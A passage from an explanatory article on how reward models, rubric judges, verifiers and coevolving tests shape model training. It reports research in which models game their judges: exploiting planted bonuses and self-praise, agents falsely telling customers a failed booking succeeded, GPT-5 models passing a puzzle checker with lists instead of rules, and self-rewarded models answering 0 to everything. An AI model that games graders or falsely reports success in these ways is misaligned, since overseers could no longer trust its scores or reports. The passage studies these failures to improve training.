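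The formula contains only differences, so the raters' choices give no information about a feature that never differed between the answers they compared. Suppose none of those answers contained an invented reference. The data then don't determine the weight on invented references, and if the language model starts inventing them later in training, their effect on the score depends on how the reward model happened to generalise.

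Features that always occur together cause a similar problem. If the more thorough answer was also the longer one in every comparison, the raters' choices don't determine whether the reward model learns to reward thoroughness, length, or some mixture of the two. Under most of these mixtures, a language model can raise its score by padding its answers.

Training usually penalises a model for drifting from its starting version, which helps by keeping its answers close to the kind that raters compared. Within that range, the reward model still gives higher scores to whatever tended to accompany raters' approval, including sycophancy.

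### Constitutions and rubrics

Written instructions make a machine judge's criterion explicit. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares pairs of answers using a short list of principles, for instance by picking the less harmful one. Its choices then replace human choices in training a reward model. Anthropic reported that models trained too long this way included stock reassurances in most of their answers to hostile prompts.

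A constitution applies the same principles to every question, whereas a rubric lists criteria for one question. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a language model decides for each criterion $k$ whether the answer meets it ($g_k = 1$) or not ($g_k = 0$). If all the criteria describe something desirable and $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, the reward is

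$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

For a question about combining two medicines, the rubric might give 5 points for naming the risk of bleeding, 3 for advising a call to the doctor and 2 for suggesting an alternative. An answer that does the first two gets 8 of 10 points, a reward of 0.8. If a criterion describes a fault, the answer earns its points when the judge finds that the fault is absent. GRPO then uses these rewards to train the model.

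### What language model judges get wrong

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines scoring bias as a systematic difference in scores between answers that differ only in surface features that don't affect their meaning. Researchers can therefore measure it by changing one such feature and having the judge score the answer again. The paper does this by adding, for example, a few filler phrases or a plausible academic citation.

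*Judging the Judges* (2026) compared formatted answers with plain prose of identical content and found that layout had the largest effect on the judges. The measured preference for formatting was +0.76 and +0.72 for two Google models, +0.68 for a Claude model, +0.40 for a Llama model and +0.10 for GPT-4o. The order in which the judge saw the answers, which had worried earlier researchers, had an effect of at most 0.04. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With so few pairs, the human figure could easily be off by ten points, but even then the most biased models would have chosen the formatted version more often than people did.

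The evidence on length is less consistent. Studies often list wordiness among the features that judges reward. But in *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), the correlation between length and score was at most 0.15, and GPT-5's answers gained no advantage from being two to four times longer than those of specially trained models. Judges may rely less on length when a technical question gives them other grounds for scoring.

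A judge may also prefer answers from itself or from related models. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model that rates its own answers highly may simply be right. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore uses three other models as the standard for quality, and reports that the style of the answers and the judge's training data both affect the bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies that found that judges prefer models from their own family, even after adjusting for quality, and models that merely function like them. If such a judge supplied the reward, it would reward models for resembling it, a goal that no developer is likely to have specified.

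Automated judges tend to accept agents' own reports of success. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*. They used simulated customer service, in which the final state of a database shows whether the agent did what the customer wanted. In one case, a booking failed because the payment did not add up, but the agent told the customer it had gone through. A judge with a generic rubric passed the run.

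Of the 62 runs in the test set, 52 had failed. With the generic rubric, the judge passed 9 of these failures. Quinn and colleagues then let a language model revise the rubric after seeing which training runs the judge had got wrong. With the revised rubric, the judge passed 6 failures, but the difference in its overall agreement with the true outcomes was not statistically significant. Adding four worked examples to the generic rubric raised the number of false passes to 17. On a shopping task, the judge passed 23 of 47 failures with the generic rubric and 22 with the revised one.

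Of the 11 runs that the generic judge passed, 9 had failed. With the revised rubric, 6 of the 8 passed runs had failed. Selection acts on the runs that pass, so an agent trained on such verdicts would learn mostly from runs that ended with a convincing report. The judge was a small model with 7 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better.

### How a judge's bias becomes a model's habit

Measuring a judge's biases does not show which of them a model will learn to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted known biases. One judge scored answers against a rubric, and another added a bonus if an answer contained a particular feature: certain words, a fixed layout, a phrase of blessing, or praise of the answer itself. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction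 following and on medical questions, once with each bias, for a total of eight runs.

In six of the runs the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. In the other two, the feature probably appeared too rarely for the bonus to reinforce it. Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478, and it began earlier where the feature was already associated with good answers. In the instruction-following runs, good answers were slightly more likely than bad ones to contain the favoured words (an odds ratio of 1.09), and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise was more common in bad answers (an odds ratio of 0.53), and its exploitation began at step 478. Six runs are few for a correlation, but the pattern is consistent with the Price equation, in which a feature that covaries with quality spreads along with it.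 The bonus then has more instances of the feature to reinforce.

Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's score on medical questions from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4. Arena-Hard, a general test that also relies on a language model judge, did not reveal all of the damage. The self-praising model from the instruction-following runs scored 10.5 on it, against 8.5 for the model trained without a planted bias.

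Even judges with no planted bias make errors that a model can exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science rubrics, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge, and had three newer models check the verdicts. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of all science criteria, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B.

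Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. A judge can therefore make far more errors on what training teaches than on ordinary answers. On a separate medical test, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and later lost a quarter of its gain.

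The 53,447 wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. The judge gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements, when it only implied what was required, or when it covered the right topic without making the precise claim the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, with nearly the same split among the three groups. These errors favour answers that mention every topic but make few precise claims.

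A better judge cannot fix a flawed rubric. After training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of medical questions when they applied the rubric. Without the rubric, the same checkers preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria met by including something, and an answer can meet "mentions side effects" by listing the wrong ones. The checkers are also language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, but noise is unlikely to explain such a large reversal within the same panel.

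*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at every training step. Criteria such as "well-organized" recur from question to question, so a model can score well by following a standard template. Changing which criteria are used makes the template less effective. The method does not address faults that no criterion covers.

### A model that marks its own work

A model can supply its own reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) had a model with 4 billion parameters solve school mathematics problems. They showed the same model each problem with its solution and asked, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the model would reply "Yes", so a probability of 0.5 gave −0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gave −0.11. The update compared six solutions to each problem and did not use the correct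 answer.

Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when a program compared the answers with the key. Using a model as the judge may work because judging a solution is often easier than finding one. The gains from both methods may be overstated, since a solution counted only if the program could find a boxed answer in it, which could have lowered the starting accuracy. Using a frozen copy of the original model as the judge worked about as well as using the model in training.

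With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer, and contained phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the model being trained found phrases that most of the judges accepted.

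Showing the judge the correct answer for 1% of the problems did largely prevent it. One possible reason is that the reward is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives a solution. If a judge that knows the answer gives a wrong solution a probability of 0.001 and a right one 0.99, their rewards differ by 6.9. If a judge without the answer gives them 0.9 and 0.99, the difference is only about 0.1. One problem with a known answer would then affect training about as much as 70 without.

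### The same training with different judges

In the method usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers. For a mathematics problem, the prompt asks the model to put its final answer in a box. The program finds the last box, compares its contents with the reference answer, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For code, the program runs the tests. Nothing else affects the score, so a correct answer gets the same score whether its explanation is clear or unreadable.

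Most comparisons between such programs and reward models change the questions along with the judge. Yin and colleagues varied the two separately. Every run started from the same 4-billion-parameter model and used PPO with the same learning rate, 5,000 prompts and 60 updates. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions mostly about science and engineering, or open-ended user requests. The judge was either a verifier or an 8-billion-parameter reward model. For the web questions, the verifier was a small model that compared the final answer with the reference answer.

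| Prompts | Judge | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
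| Mathematics and chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Mathematics and chat | Verifier and reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

MATH-500 and AIME test mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure win rates in open-ended conversation, with another language model as the judge.

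In mathematics and programming, neither the prompts nor the judge made much difference. The model trained on chat requests never had its answers compared with a reference, yet it nearly matched the one trained on mathematics with a verifier. Reasoning errors on MATH-500 fell from 26.6% to about 20%, so better formatting doesn't explain all of the gains. Models trained with the verifier did slightly better on the hardest competition problems and on a second programming test, where they scored 61% to 62%, compared with 56% to 58% for models trained with the reward model on the same prompts.

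In conversation, both the judge and the prompts mattered. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval with mathematics prompts and 12.7 points with web questions. With the reward model as judge, scores rose further as the prompts became more open-ended. A model trained elsewhere with the same web verifier reached only 30.3, despite training on 46 times as many questions. The effect of the prompts fits the Price equation, in which a trait must vary before selection can act on it. Solutions to a mathematics problem differ little in conversational quality, so even a suitable judge has little to choose between.

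Training in two stages was another compromise. Training first on mathematics with a verifier and then on chat with the reward model produced the best MATH-500 score, 83.2, but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval. In the reverse order, the mathematics stage lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2. The number of chat prompts mattered more for conversation than for mathematics. With 1,000 of them, the model already scored 76.4 on MATH-500 but only 34.8 on AlpacaEval, although the larger sets also came with more updates.

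The pattern held for a model with 8 billion parameters and for two smaller reward models. The conversation scores need more caution, because the reward model and the test's judge may give high scores to the same kinds of answers. Yin and colleagues therefore repeated part of the test with a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The chat-trained model still scored higher, but its lead over the verifier runs on AlpacaEval shrank from 26–31 points to 11–13. It also kept its lead on Arena-Hard after an adjustment for length and formatting.

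Some of the similarity between judges in the mathematics scores could come from abilities that the starting model already had. Shao and colleagues found that a related Qwen model improved greatly when they rewarded it by coin toss. Yin and colleagues' main comparison did not test for this effect, because none of its eight training configurations used a meaningless reward.

These findings are all about ability. Two models that both score 79% on MATH-500 could still behave differently when a user insists on a wrong answer, and none of the tests in the table would detect that difference. A reward model that gives agreement higher scores would widen it, while a verifier that checks only the boxed answer would not.

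### People and machines compared

| Judge | Cost | Consistency | What it covers | What it tends to let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | High for every verdict | Raters often disagree | Anything they notice in the time they have | Flattery, persuasive errors |
| Reward model | Human comparisons once, then little | Same answer, same score | Features that varied in the comparisons | Features that went along with approval |
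| Language model with a rubric | One or more model calls per answer | Varies with the model and its settings | Whatever the rubric lists | Formatting, claims of success, partly met criteria |
| Checking program | Least, once a reference exists | Usually identical every time | The final answer or the test results | Anything the check does not examine |

Good machine judges are not obviously worse than people on single verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their three checkers agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts usually agree with each other. However, people can notice a fault that nobody thought to list, which is hard to do with a rubric.

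Consistency is usually an advantage in a judge, but it makes errors easier to exploit. Suppose two judges have the same measured accuracy: each passes every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. The first passes wrong answers at random, so a wrong answer scores 0.1 on average and a right one scores 1, and selection clearly favours right answers. The second passes exactly the wrong answers that contain a certain phrase, so a model that always uses the phrase scores 1 every time, as much as a model that solves the problems.

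*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) uses a similar distinction to reconcile two sets of findings. In some experiments, training still worked when up to 20% of verdicts were randomly wrong, while in others a systematic error led to widespread reward hacking. Hacking increased when the evaluator accepted the same kind of wrong answer on many prompts. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model, because a trick learned on one prompt could no longer spread to the others through shared parameters.

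### Whether a checkable reward is a safe one

When a program checks a system's output, flattery, tone and layout don't affect the verdict. This removes the judge's taste from the reward, but a verifiable reward isn't necessarily safe, because what the program checks can still differ from what its designers wanted.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied this gap with a logic puzzle. The model gets descriptions of several trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and has to find the rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The usual program checks only whether the answer sorts the listed trains correctly, so an answer that just lists each train's direction, such as "train 0 is eastbound", also passes. To catch such answers, Helff and colleagues checked every answer again with all the trains and cars renamed, which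 makes a list of names fail but doesn't affect a real rule.

Models trained with verifiable rewards, including the GPT-5 family, often submitted lists. The GPT-4 models and others without such training never did. GPT-5-mini produced none at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at the middle setting and 84 at the highest. Across all the models, 40 lists came from the ten easier levels and 458 from the ten harder ones. Some models wrote the list as a rule that named individual cars. Helff and colleagues see this as a sign of concealment, but the task asked for a rule, so a model could use that form without trying to hide what it was doing.

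Those models differ in many ways besides their training reward, so Helff and colleagues also trained two otherwise identical models with different programs checking their answers. With the usual check, a gap between how many answers passed and how many still passed after the trains were renamed opened midway through training and kept widening. When training used the renamed trains for the check, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the check caused the habit, although it comes from a single type of puzzle.

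In this case, a better program solved the problem. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) found exploitable errors in checking programs for mathematics, code and calls to software tools, and recommends attacking a checker with unusual inputs before training begins. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes auditing some of the answers during training and using the results to correct the updates. Both approaches require someone who can say what a correct answer is.

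Training with a check that judges every answer correctly can also produce the wrong habit. Rentschler and Roberts trained models on problems accompanied by their correct answers, then tested them on problems accompanied by randomly chosen wrong answers. Because this changes the model's situation, it comes closer to testing a goal than a benchmark score does. A model trained with an accurate checking program mostly built its reasoning around whatever answer it was given, as did a model whose judge was asked "Is the answer correct?" A third model, whose judge was asked whether the solution followed logically from the problem even if the result was wrong, ignored the wrong answers and solved over 80% of the problems.

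In another experiment, they trained a model on reading comprehension with an exact check of the answers, and then added a judge that assessed whether the text supported each answer. On new texts that contradicted common knowledge, the share of answers that followed the text rose from 61.8% to 70.4%. But average accuracy on the original kinds of question fell from 62.1% to 57.0%, and on one set of them it fell from 50.7% to 24.2%.

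## Judges that change with the systems they judge

Most of the judges described so far did not change as systems adapted to them, so a loophole stayed open until a person noticed it. A judge that evolves or trains alongside the systems can close loopholes without human help, but it can also start accepting wrong answers that the systems have learned to give.

### Tests that evolve

A sorting network is a fixed list of exchanges. Each exchange compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Between 1962 and 1969, researchers cut the shortest known list for sorting 16 numbers from 65 exchanges to 60. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, tried to match that record by evolving a population of 65,536 networks, which started with the first 32 exchanges of the known designs.

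In Hillis's first version, a network's score was the share of a random sample of inputs that it sorted correctly, and the better half of the population became parents. The best resulting network used 65 exchanges. Hillis found two reasons why the population got stuck. First, one or a few fairly good networks spread early and took over, and improving them would have required changes that initially made them worse. Second, the tests had become too easy. If every surviving network sorts the same 98 of 100 inputs, only the other two can distinguish a better network from a worse one.

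He then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 inputs, and it scored a point for every input that its opposing network failed to sort. The best network now had 61 exchanges, and the populations kept changing even after tens of thousands of generations. Once a flawed network became common, inputs that exposed its flaw spread and lowered its score, which gave rarer networks a chance to spread. Testing also took less computation, because a few hard inputs were enough.

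Hillis reports the best network from each method but not how many runs each method had. He also tried tests that varied without evolving, but says only that the evolving tests gave the most interesting results, so some of the benefit may have come from variety alone. The parasites chose only the inputs, so they could make the test harder but could not change what counted as sorted.

### Beating the latest opponent

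Success in a chase can be measured only against an opponent. Nolfi and Floreano, in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, evolved simulated predators and prey in an arena 47 cm wide. The predator had a camera. The prey could drive twice as fast but could sense only objects within 3 or 4 cm. A predator scored 1 if it touched the prey within 500 steps and 0 if it didn't, and the prey scored the reverse. Each robot faced the best opponents from the previous ten generations.

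Nolfi and Floreano evolved predator and prey robots against each other for 100 generations, then tested the best robots of every generation against the best opponents of every generation. Averaged over ten runs, later robots did no better than earlier ones, because both sides kept returning to old strategies. Predators that chased their prey did well against prey that stayed still near a wall, so prey evolved to drive fast. Fast prey outran these predators, but predators that waited for prey to come close could catch it. Prey then went back to staying still, which works against predators that wait, and predators went back to chasing. In one run, the prey started driving fast at generation 21, stopped 15 generations later, and returned to it at generations 58 and 98.

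A simpler cycle needs only three strategies. Suppose B beats A in 90% of games, C beats B in 90%, and A beats C in 90%, while each strategy wins half its games against a copy of itself. In each generation, selection keeps whichever strategy does best against the previous winner.

| Generation | Winner | Wins against the previous generation | Wins against generation 1 | Average against A, B and C |
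|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | – | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | B | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 3 | C | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | A | 90% | 50% | 50% |

By generation 301 the winner is A again, even though each new winner beat the previous one 300 times in a row. Selection may even reject a real improvement. Suppose a mutation produces D, which beats each of the other three in 60% of games. If the last winner was B, D scores 60% but C scores 90%, so selection keeps C. If the judge were an equal mixture of A, B and C, D would score 60% and the others 50% each, so selection would keep D.

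Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, call progress against current opponents local, progress against earlier ones historical, and progress against all possible opponents global. The winners in the table make only local progress. Cycles are common because selection usually rewards only local progress, and an old strategy that beats the current opponent may be just a few mutations away. There may also be no strategy that beats every opponent. In three of Nolfi and Floreano's four set-ups, robots that evolved from scratch against a single fixed champion soon beat it. Nolfi and Floreano argue that if every strategy has a simple counter, the best a population can do is switch strategies quickly, and the cycle isn't a failure.

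One remedy is a "hall of fame", which keeps the best robots from every past generation as opponents. In the predator and prey experiment, it produced steady historical progress. But when Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a camera as well, robots that had faced only recent opponents tended to beat robots that had trained against the hall of fame. Simione and Nolfi suggest that robots can overfit to the archive, learning to beat the stored opponents rather than opponents in general.

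One algorithm for coevolving predator and prey robots also tests them against opponents they did not evolve against. Ten robots evolve for 100 generations against ten varied opponents. The algorithm then scores old and new robots against all 80 opponents and keeps the best 80, which removes robots that improved against the ten but got worse against the rest. In five runs of 150,000 generations, a plain algorithm without this filter made no historical or global progress. With the filter, the final predators scored about 0.25 against the prey of their own time and 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Global progress was statistically detectable up to generation 80,000 for predators and 120,000 for prey. The predators' scores against current prey fell over the run even as they became better hunters, so scores against current opponents can miss real progress as well as suggest progress that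 did not happen.

Opponents that improve gradually also help a population start improving. In their most complex set-up, Nolfi and Floreano tried to evolve predators against the best prey from earlier runs. In 8 of 10 attempts, the predators never caught this prey more than 15% of the time, because nearly all of the first predators scored zero, which left selection almost no differences to act on. Predators that had evolved with their prey caught the best prey at least 25% of the time in 9 of 10 runs.

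### Provers and verifiers

In language model training, a second model can take the place of Hillis's parasites. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a problem with checking only final answers. A model trained only to get school mathematics right wrote solutions that became hard to follow and eventually almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately than the original model's.

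Kirchner and colleagues therefore added a smaller model, the verifier, which estimates whether a solution is correct. The larger model, the prover, plays two roles. As a "helpful" prover it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and as a "sneaky" prover it should write wrong ones that do. Ideally, the verifier would accept every solution from the helpful prover, all of them correct (completeness), and no prover of the same kind could get it to accept a wrong one (soundness). Training alternates between the two models:

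1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using an answer key and solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover writes several solutions in one of its roles. Any that the verifier scores below average earn −1. The others earn the amount by which they beat the average, with a minus sign if a helpful solution is wrong or a sneaky one is right.

Keeping the earlier provers' solutions serves the same purpose as the hall of fame. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find a convincing error. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and correct much more often. The sneaky prover's solutions became harder for people to judge, but this result is from a pilot study with design flaws.

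A stronger verifier was not always better. Training worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 as much computing power as the prover's. At 1/10,000, training was unstable, and the provers were weak and hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the provers solved problems well but their solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, although they can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. A small verifier may push the prover to spell out its steps, which also helps people reading in a hurry.

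Training for legibility reduced accuracy. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) splits the work between a solver, trained only on correctness, and a translator that rewrites the solution for the verifier without changing the answer. This system solved 56.9% of problems, almost the same as the solver alone, while Kim and Lee's version of the original game reached only 22.3%. They acknowledge that part of the gap between the two systems may arise because the prover in their version of the original game couldn't reason before writing its proof. They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

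### Models that reward their own answers

Prover-verifier training still relies on an answer key. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model without one. The model answered each mathematics problem 32 times, and each answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise. As the model changes, its most common answers change too, which changes the success condition.

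At first, rewarding agreement among a model's attempts worked about as well as training on the correct answers. But on one large set of problems, accuracy on separate test problems peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had started writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller model that worked out the right results for a problem about a sugar solution and another about a spinning wheel, then gave 0 as its final answer to both. All its attempts agreed on 0, so it earned full reward.

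*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, a majority reward drives the model towards giving its most likely answer every time. A model that starts out giving the right answer 30% of the time and scatters the rest over many wrong ones ends up always right, but one that starts out giving the right answer 40% of the time and a single wrong answer 60% of the time ends up always wrong.

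The early success is harder to explain, since accuracy also rose on problems where the majority was wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that each update combines many questions and changes parameters they all share. In typical batches, a question's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. On 82% of the 76 questions they examined with a wrong majority answer, the combined update still pushed the model towards the correct answer.

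As with a fixed judge's errors, wrong labels do harm mainly when they push in the same direction. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of questions with a wrong label and $B$ the number of questions in an update. Let $\rho_g$ measure how closely the updates from correct labels agree across questions, and $\rho_e$ how closely the errors agree. If errors and correct updates are of similar size, Wilson and colleagues' formula becomes

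$$R^2 = \varepsilon\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

where $R$ is the size of the sideways push relative to the correct update. Take $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $\rho_g = 0.02$, which is close to a value they measured. If the errors are unrelated ($\rho_e = 0$), $R$ is 0.22 with 256 questions and 0.02 with 25,600. If the errors agree as much as the correct labels do, $R$ is 0.35 and 0.30, so a larger batch hardly helps. In their tests, flipping 30% of the correct labels at random left the direction of the update intact, while flipping the same share by a common rule ruined it.

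Answering 0 to everything is an extreme case of errors that agree. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) cites work that attributes some collapses to the shared parameters. Wilson and colleagues compared single updates at several points in training, and a full run with correct labels still ended ahead. The gains that Shafayat and colleagues found should also be treated with some caution, because they used the Qwen model that improved even when coin tosses decided its reward.

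Developers can stop training before the collapse, but they need some problems with known answers to tell when to stop. Including a small share of such problems in training also helps, as Rentschler and Roberts found when a model judged its own solutions. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that training stayed stable without any known answers when the reward also drew on rephrased versions of each question, perhaps because it is harder for a model to give matching answers to different wordings without solving the question.

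### When the criterion tightens and when it drifts

A changing judge makes the criterion stricter if it is rewarded for exposing errors and something outside both systems determines what counts as an error. Hillis's parasites scored only when a sorting network left numbers out of order, and Kirchner and colleagues' verifier was trained on solutions labeled using known correct answers. The judge must also keep testing for old tricks, or the systems can return to them.

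Neither the tests nor the networks should get too far ahead. If every set of tests defeats every network, all networks score zero, so selection can't favor the better ones. Researchers call this disengagement. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) suggests making the tests, or parasites, less harsh, and reports that this can help when evolving sorting networks.

A judge and the system it judges drift together when agreement earns the reward, or when both make the same mistakes and no outside check can reveal them. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. The original, untrained judge accepted 65% of the model's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards, so acceptance rose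 because the errors had become more convincing, and not just because the judge had become more lenient.

Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by preventing the model from reasoning in writing. The gap between the pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so it can grow larger when the model is less accurate. When the model could reason in writing, it was right about 84% of the time and the gap was only about 9 percentage points.

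Adding judges did little to help. A panel of models from three families, with unanimous agreement required, still passed 55% of the wrong answers after training. Shared errors can also make judges too strict. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when judges share a bias against a certain kind of correct answer, the trained model learns to refuse questions it could have answered, and using several judges doesn't remove the problem.

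Zhou prevented the drift by training on verdicts from a judge that had to write down its own answer before assessing the model's. This judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was only told to recompute the answer as part of its check. But the judge could solve about 93% of the problems by itself. A judge that works this way accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, which is more likely on problems it can't solve, especially if it is the same model as the one it assesses.

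## How strict the selection is

A selection criterion can be strict because the test is hard or because few candidates get through, and one does not imply the other. A university that admits the top 10% of its applicants rejects 90% every year, however good they are. A driving test with a fixed pass mark may pass one learner in ten at first and nine in ten once driving schools learn what examiners look for, even though the test is just as hard.

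Floreano and colleagues kept the best fifth of their foraging robots in every generation, so the score a robot needed to reproduce rose as the robots improved. A program that checks mathematics answers applies a fixed standard, so the selection pressure weakens as more answers meet the standard and disappears once they all do.

### Keeping the top of a distribution

Truncation selection means ranking all candidates by a score, keeping a fixed share from the top and discarding the rest. Animal breeders have long used a formula for what it achieves, which Dekkers, in *Basic Principles of Response to Selection*, a set of course notes, gives as

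$$S = i \, r \, \sigma$$

Here $S$ is how far the survivors' average quality exceeds the average of all candidates, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality, and $r$ is the correlation between score and quality. The selection intensity, $i$, is how many standard deviations the survivors' average score is above the overall average. If scores are normally distributed, $i$ is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off divided by the share kept. For the top 10%, the cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations above the average and the height there is 0.1755, so $i$ is 0.1755/0.10, or about 1.75.

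Suppose score and quality correlate at 0.5. The survivors then stand out from the other candidates as follows, in standard deviations:

| Share kept | Advantage in score | Advantage in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1.68 |

Stricter selection gives better survivors, but the gap between their scores and their quality widens from 0.88 when selection keeps the top 10% to 1.33 when it keeps the top 1%. Each tightening discards nine tenths of the remaining candidates but improves the survivors' quality by less than the one before.

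The rest of the score advantage is error, meaning anything that raises the score without raising quality. For example, the correlation between score and quality is 0.5 if quality has a variance of 1 and an independent error has a variance of 3. The score then has a standard deviation of 2, so the top 1% average 5.33 points above the mean, with 1.33 points coming from quality and 4 from error. If the error is luck, it does no lasting harm, because offspring don't inherit it. But if the error comes from a lasting disposition, such as a habit of writing whatever the grader scores highly, selection has favoured that disposition more strongly than quality.

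Mild selection can achieve more than strict selection if its scores track quality more closely. Dekkers describes a hypothetical breeding programme for milk yield that keeps 2% of bulls to father the next bulls. The bulls' scores have a correlation of 0.9 with genetic quality, and the chosen bulls are 2.18 standard deviations better than average. Selection of the mothers is four times as strict, keeping 0.5% of cows, but the cows' scores have a correlation of only 0.6, and the chosen cows are 1.73 standard deviations better than average.

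### When a few errors are very large

With normally distributed errors, stricter selection always raises quality, though more and more slowly. With other kinds of error, it can lower quality. In a hypothetical example, the score equals quality exactly, except that one candidate in 1,000 has found a loophole worth 100 extra points. Quality again has a standard deviation of 1, and finding the loophole is unrelated to it.

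| Share kept | Average quality, normal error | Average quality, rare loophole |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 1.74 |
| 1% | 1.33 | 2.43 |
| 0.1% | 1.68 | 0 |

When selection keeps the top 1% of candidates or more, the score with the loophole works much better than the other score. At 0.1%, every candidate that survives does so because of the loophole, and the survivors are no better than candidates picked at random. A developer who had tried only the first two settings would have had good reason to make the selection even stricter.

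Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Let the score be $X + V$, where $V$ is quality and $X$ is an independent error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the error is heavy-tailed, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, then (under mild further conditions)

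$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathrm{E}[V \mid X+V \ge t] = \mathrm{E}[V]$$

As the bar $t$ rises, the average quality of those who clear it falls back to the average of everybody.

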